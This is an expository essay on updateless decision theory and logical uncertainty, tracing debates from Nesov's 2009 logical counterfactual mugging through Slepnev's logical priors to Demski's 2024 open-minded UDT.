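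McAllister had described an agent running UDT 1.1 in much the same way. The agent may assign a probability to the statement that Q is Even, or even to the statement that the digit 2 stands for an even number. But it calculates the expected utility of a policy and acts on the result without considering whether the calculation is correct. We can still ask, from the outside, whether the agent works as its designers intended.

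An agent can be unsure about a piece of arithmetic or use the same arithmetic as a step in its reasoning. The difference between observational and logical knowledge therefore depends partly on how the agent uses a fact, and less on what the fact is about. Nesov accepted that reasoning is fallible and that an agent has to rely on some reasoning, but said it wasn't clear to him how to merge the two "seamlessly".

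## Should an agent also refuse to update on mathematical facts?

Nesov's calculation gives Even and Odd a weight of 0.5 each. A commenter in the 2011 thread objected that Q is either Even in every world or Odd in every world, so you can't weigh the two as you would the results of a coin toss. Nesov replied that a decision-maker has to consider possibilities that may later prove impossible.

His reply is easy to accept before you know the answer, but harder once you have a proof that Q is Even and the Odd worlds still count in your decision. The argument over whether those worlds should count began in 2009, and its usual example is a digit of pi.

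### Nesov's digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin in his earlier counterfactual mugging problem with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. An even digit counts as tails, so Omega asks you for the $100, and an odd digit counts as heads. Nesov wanted this logical counterfactual mugging to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth couldn't have been different.

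The difficulty is that the next digit of pi is 5, but whether Omega gives you the $10,000 depends on its prediction of what you would do if the digit were even. Suppose you are a program that computes the digit and gives $100 only if it is odd. If Omega ran the program to make its prediction, the program would compute 5 and give the $100, so Omega would reward you. This way, you would collect the prize for odd digits without ever paying for even ones.

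Nesov's Omega first edits the program. It replaces the test for whether the digit is odd, which would normally return "true", with the fixed value "false". The program now amounts to "if false, give $100", so you get no prize. The edit introduces no contradiction, because the result is a valid program that differs from yours.

According to Nesov, when we imagine that a coin fell the other way, we likewise replace the remembered result and leave the rest of the mind unchanged. A coin's result is a single item that is easy to find, whereas a program might compute pi in some unrecognisable form. Nesov thought the meaning of the question would determine which part to change.

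Wei Dai asked whether you should also pay if the number were the 10,000th positive integer, or just 0, and if so, how Omega would compute a counterfactual where 0 is odd. After more thought, he decided that there is "no objective answer" to what you would do if the 10,001st digit were even, because the result depends on the details of Omega's code. If the prize were big enough and you knew that code, you would rewrite yourself to make Omega's prediction come out in your favour. Dai concluded that no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent on such problems, so any agent would sometimes want to replace its own algorithm.

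Nesov agreed that some facts are harder to edit than others. A digit of pi has little to do with the rest of what you know, while the parity of 1 affects almost everything. But he thought the method applied to both kinds. When someone asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8, he answered "Which 3*3?", because you have to locate a fact in a particular system before you can change it there.

Dai later suggested that the problem was really about uncertainty over your own source code. If your test returns "true", either the digit is odd or you are an edited copy inside Omega's prediction. You can't tell which, so it is better to act as if you didn't know the digit. Dai had not worked out the details, but he thought such an agent would pay while still believing that a logical truth couldn't have been otherwise.

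### From the calculator to the mugging

Dai's objection doesn't apply when Omega predicts what you would do if you were *told* that the digit is even. That question has an objective answer, which Omega can find by running your code on that input. Nesov's calculator problem is of this kind, since the calculator's display is an input and Omega predicts your response to "even".

To connect it with the logical mugging, let the calculator's error rate e vary. The advantage of commanding "odd" over "even" is then

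0.5(1 − e) − 0.5e = 0.5 − e.

The first term comes from the worlds where Q is Odd and the second from those where it is Even. As e falls from 0.01 to zero, the advantage rises from 0.49 to 0.5, so better evidence that Q is Even strengthens the case for commanding "odd".

Now suppose that Q really is Even. The whole gain then lies in worlds that are mathematically impossible. The only possible worlds your command affects are those where the calculator makes a mistake, and "odd" is the wrong answer in those worlds. If the calculator never made mistakes, your command would affect no possible world.

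Adding money turns this into the logical mugging. Let the command "odd" cost you $100, and let a correct sheet on the "odd" side be worth $10,000. You see "even" half the time, so commanding "odd" is better by

$10,000 × (0.5 − e) − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 − $10,000 × e.

At e = 0 this is $4,950, which equals the value of paying in the mugging. Someone who commands "odd" with Nesov's calculator but refuses to pay in the logical mugging therefore has to explain which step in the reasoning fails. Reducing the error rate isn't obviously the faulty step. A more promising candidate is the step from reading an answer on a display to working it out yourself, which was the subject of Slepnev's 2012 argument.

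### Slepnev's successor argument

His starting point was Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). You are an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. You check the digit and Omega is right. The staples agent then asks you to hand over control, because before you knew the digit you would have wanted a deal in which whichever of you got control handed it to the other. The deal would have replaced your 50% chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips with a 50% chance of 10²⁰.

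In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Slepnev reduced this to a logical mugging in which you choose your decision algorithm before you can compute the digit, but can compute it by the time Omega asks for money. His argument goes as follows:

1. An AI that can't compute the digit has to write a successor program, P, which will be able to. The AI receives whatever utility results.
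2. P will face the logical mugging, so the AI has to decide only whether P pays when asked.
3. For the AI, writing a P that pays is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. If the AI gives each parity a 50% chance, it accepts the bet and writes a P that pays.

P then calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and pays anyway. To P, this is like having to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. To act as it would want its successor to act, the AI seems to need what Slepnev called a "logical prior", a set of weights on mathematical possibilities that it fixes at the start and keeps even after ruling some of them out. He found this conclusion "pretty startling" and asked whether it could be avoided.

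The argument assumes that the AI can bet on arithmetic as it would on a coin. One participant doubted that ordinary probability theory allows this, because you can't consistently be certain of the axioms and also give a 50% chance to a digit that the axioms determine. Another replied that the 50% is consistent with what you know until you do the calculation. Slepnev's argument needs the 50% to be consistent only in this weaker sense, but an agent with a logical prior has to keep using the 50% after the calculation.

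### Four replies

The commenter jacobt thought the problem was not well defined. If the digit is odd, anyone who checks it will find that it is odd, so there is no fact about what you would have done after verifying that it was even. This is close to Dai's 2009 objection. Someone who replied to jacobt conceded that Omega, like the agent, has to reason about an impossible world.

Another reply proposed that when two statements about an impossible case are both provable, Omega should go with the one that has the shorter proof. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent is plainly programmed to pay. Then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a short proof that follows the code. "If the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay" is also provable, because anything follows from a false assumption, but proving it requires computing the digit first. Omega would therefore predict payment.

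The rule fails if the digit has a very short proof, and one participant asked why the agent should suffer for that. Someone suggested that a fact only works as a logical coin if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. If the "coin" were as obvious as 1 = 1, the agent would have known the result in advance and would never have agreed to pay. This limits Slepnev's argument to facts that the agent, or whoever built it, could not have worked out when making the decision.

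A third commenter called the logical prior a "type error" because an agent can care about structures, such as possible universes, but not about statements, which only describe structures. A prior over abstract structures might still make sense. This objection affects what a logical prior should look like, but it doesn't settle whether to pay.

A commenter made the most direct challenge by comparing boxes with calculators. A box may be full in some possible worlds and empty in others, so you can look inside to learn which of those worlds you might be in. Working calculators give the same answer in every world, so a reading is evidence about the whole collection of worlds. Standard UDT evaluates policies over a fixed collection, and the agent uses observations only to locate itself within it. If a calculation shows that part of the collection was never possible, the agent has a reason to evaluate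 every policy again. The commenter didn't know how to balance the earlier and later evaluations, but thought the answer in this puzzle seemed to be "don't pay up".

Nesov's unreliable calculator is partly like a box, because its errors vary from world to world, and partly like a working calculator, because the parity of Q is the same in every world. His solution treats the whole reading as information about which world you are in, and this reply questions that treatment.

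One participant in the same discussion distinguished between what kind of AI to write and what decision theory to follow yourself. The participant thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer to the first question, but that the second, which Dai was asking, seemed much harder. Slepnev's argument is strong on the first question because the builder doesn't know the digit. It is weaker for an agent that already knows the digit and was never in the builder's position.

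### Attempts to build a logical prior

Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in September 2013. His *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* compares a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit with a "smart" one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1. The stupid agent should pay and the smart one should refuse, but if the stupid agent had to program the smart one, it would program it to pay. Slepnev wanted an agent that would pay in the mugging but still calculate the digit before taking an ordinary bet on it.

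He and Paul Christiano supplied most of the ideas. One attempt added axioms at random and checked only for short proofs of inconsistency, but it could reach a point where neither an axiom nor its negation was safe to add. Another scored theories by how nearly consistent they were, but it allowed a single assumption to imply both a statement and its negation.

The version that worked assigns weights to several theories, some of which may be inconsistent. For example, one might be ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another might be ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that it is odd. The agent samples random valid proofs from these theories, with probabilities that depend on their length, and keeps those that derive a utility from a given choice. It then uses the proportion of these proofs that derive each utility as that utility's probability.

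On its own, the method would make the agent bet on the digit without calculating it. Slepnev therefore used Dai's idea of having the agent choose a program to run instead of an action. The best program for a straight bet calculates the digit first, and the best program for the mugging pays. He named the result UDT 1.5 rather than UDT 2, in case it turned out to be wrong.

Abram Demski continued this work in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016). His intuition was to "bite the bullet" and be updateless about logic too, because this maximizes expected value from the standpoint of an agent that doesn't yet know the facts. He also reported Scott Garrabrant's argument that you might be inside Omega's simulation, where Omega could have tampered with your logic to make you see a false digit. Since you can't rule this out, you should follow the policy you would have endorsed in advance. Like Dai's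 suggestion about source code, this argument gives you a reason to pay without treating false arithmetic as a real possibility.

Demski built a different prior, under which learning that an outside theorem prover has found a proof changes your beliefs just as finding the proof yourself would. He had not shown that these beliefs become consistent as proofs accumulate. In a follow-up, *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, he described a worse problem. If an agent updates on proofs by the ordinary rules of probability, someone can manipulate its beliefs by choosing which theorems to prove to it. The agent expects this to take extraordinary luck, but we can see from outside that a simple search for proofs would be enough. Demski thought we shouldn't accept the agent's judgement that it is better off updating this way.

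A different obstacle arises in *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, which concerns predictors that favour patterns with short descriptions. The digits of pi have a very short description, and a sequence that matches them for a long time and then departs from them has a longer one. A powerful predictor of this kind therefore already assigns high probability to the correct digit and almost none to the alternative that a logical prior is supposed to preserve.

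According to *Doubts about Updatelessness*, there may be no clean way to suppose a false digit. Other algorithms can reach the same digit by random sampling or by working on encrypted data, so Omega would have to lie about those as well. This makes Dai's worry about 0 being odd apply to pi too. A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* adds that an agent too weak to prove the digit's value is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute, so it can't rule out that Omega would reward every agent, including those that refuse to pay.

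### Paying for the same digit every week

By 2024, Demski had become more doubtful about never updating. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, you would have received $10,000 every week. Standard UDT pays forever, because the calculation never changes. Demski suspects that many people will feel foolish by the hundredth week, and sooner if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

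He also has an argument that doesn't depend on this feeling. Suppose your prior gives a 50% chance to "Lizard World", where the inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to update everywhere else. If the reward is large enough, UDT refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even though you have long known that you are on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds, although we usually assume that it contains nothing like Lizard World.

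One remedy Demski considers is "Eventual Learning". The agent still follows UDT, but its prior gradually takes in more of its past observations, so that it eventually updates on any given fact. It would pay Omega for a while and then stop. An imaginary critic in the post objects that an agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that nobody has proved that UDT agents avoid rewriting themselves, and that an agent with a poor prior would probably rewrite itself. His main point is that we are still working out which prior to use, so we should be able to revise it. He doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

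An agent can revise its prior without updating on every proof. A comment on *in defense of open minded udt* explains that "open-minded updatelessness" originally meant changing the prior when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to choose priors. An agent that learns a proof that a digit is even is not obviously doing either.

Demski also sketches a compromise in which the two branches bargain. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will come five times. You choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of your final wealth in the two branches. Two payments give $20,500 in one branch and $300 in the other, with a product of 6,150,000, and three give $30,500 and $200, with a product of 6,100,000. So you pay twice and then refuse. Demski calls this a toy analysis, and it depends on multiplying the two amounts instead of averaging them.

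### Updating on computations only

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* would rely on the prior for physics but learn about logic, though there was not yet a formal proof that this leads to something like Eventual Learning. A similar proposal is to update on your own computations but not on your observations. Thinking more clearly then never leaves you worse off by your own standards, and you can still cooperate in the more ordinary problems that involve predictors. You do lose money in logical muggings, but these may be rare, and if you expect one you can commit yourself in advance, for instance by building another agent that will pay. This other agent is Slepnev's successor, and the proposal accepts the inconsistency he pointed out as a minor drawback.

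The later debate seems not to have used Nesov's calculator problem, and little new argument appears to have been made in 2025 or 2026. The most recent link listed under *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* is from an April 2025 comment. But the calculator is a good test of this last proposal. Under it, you don't update on the calculator's display, because that is an observation, so you command "odd". If you work out for yourself that Q is Even, you do update, and you command "even".

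With a calculator that never makes mistakes, your command would then depend on whether you used the calculator or did the calculation in your head. Nesov's Counterfactual Proof variant and McAllister's view of the brain as a calculator both count against that distinction. Anyone who wants to update only on computations has to explain what makes a computation the agent's own.
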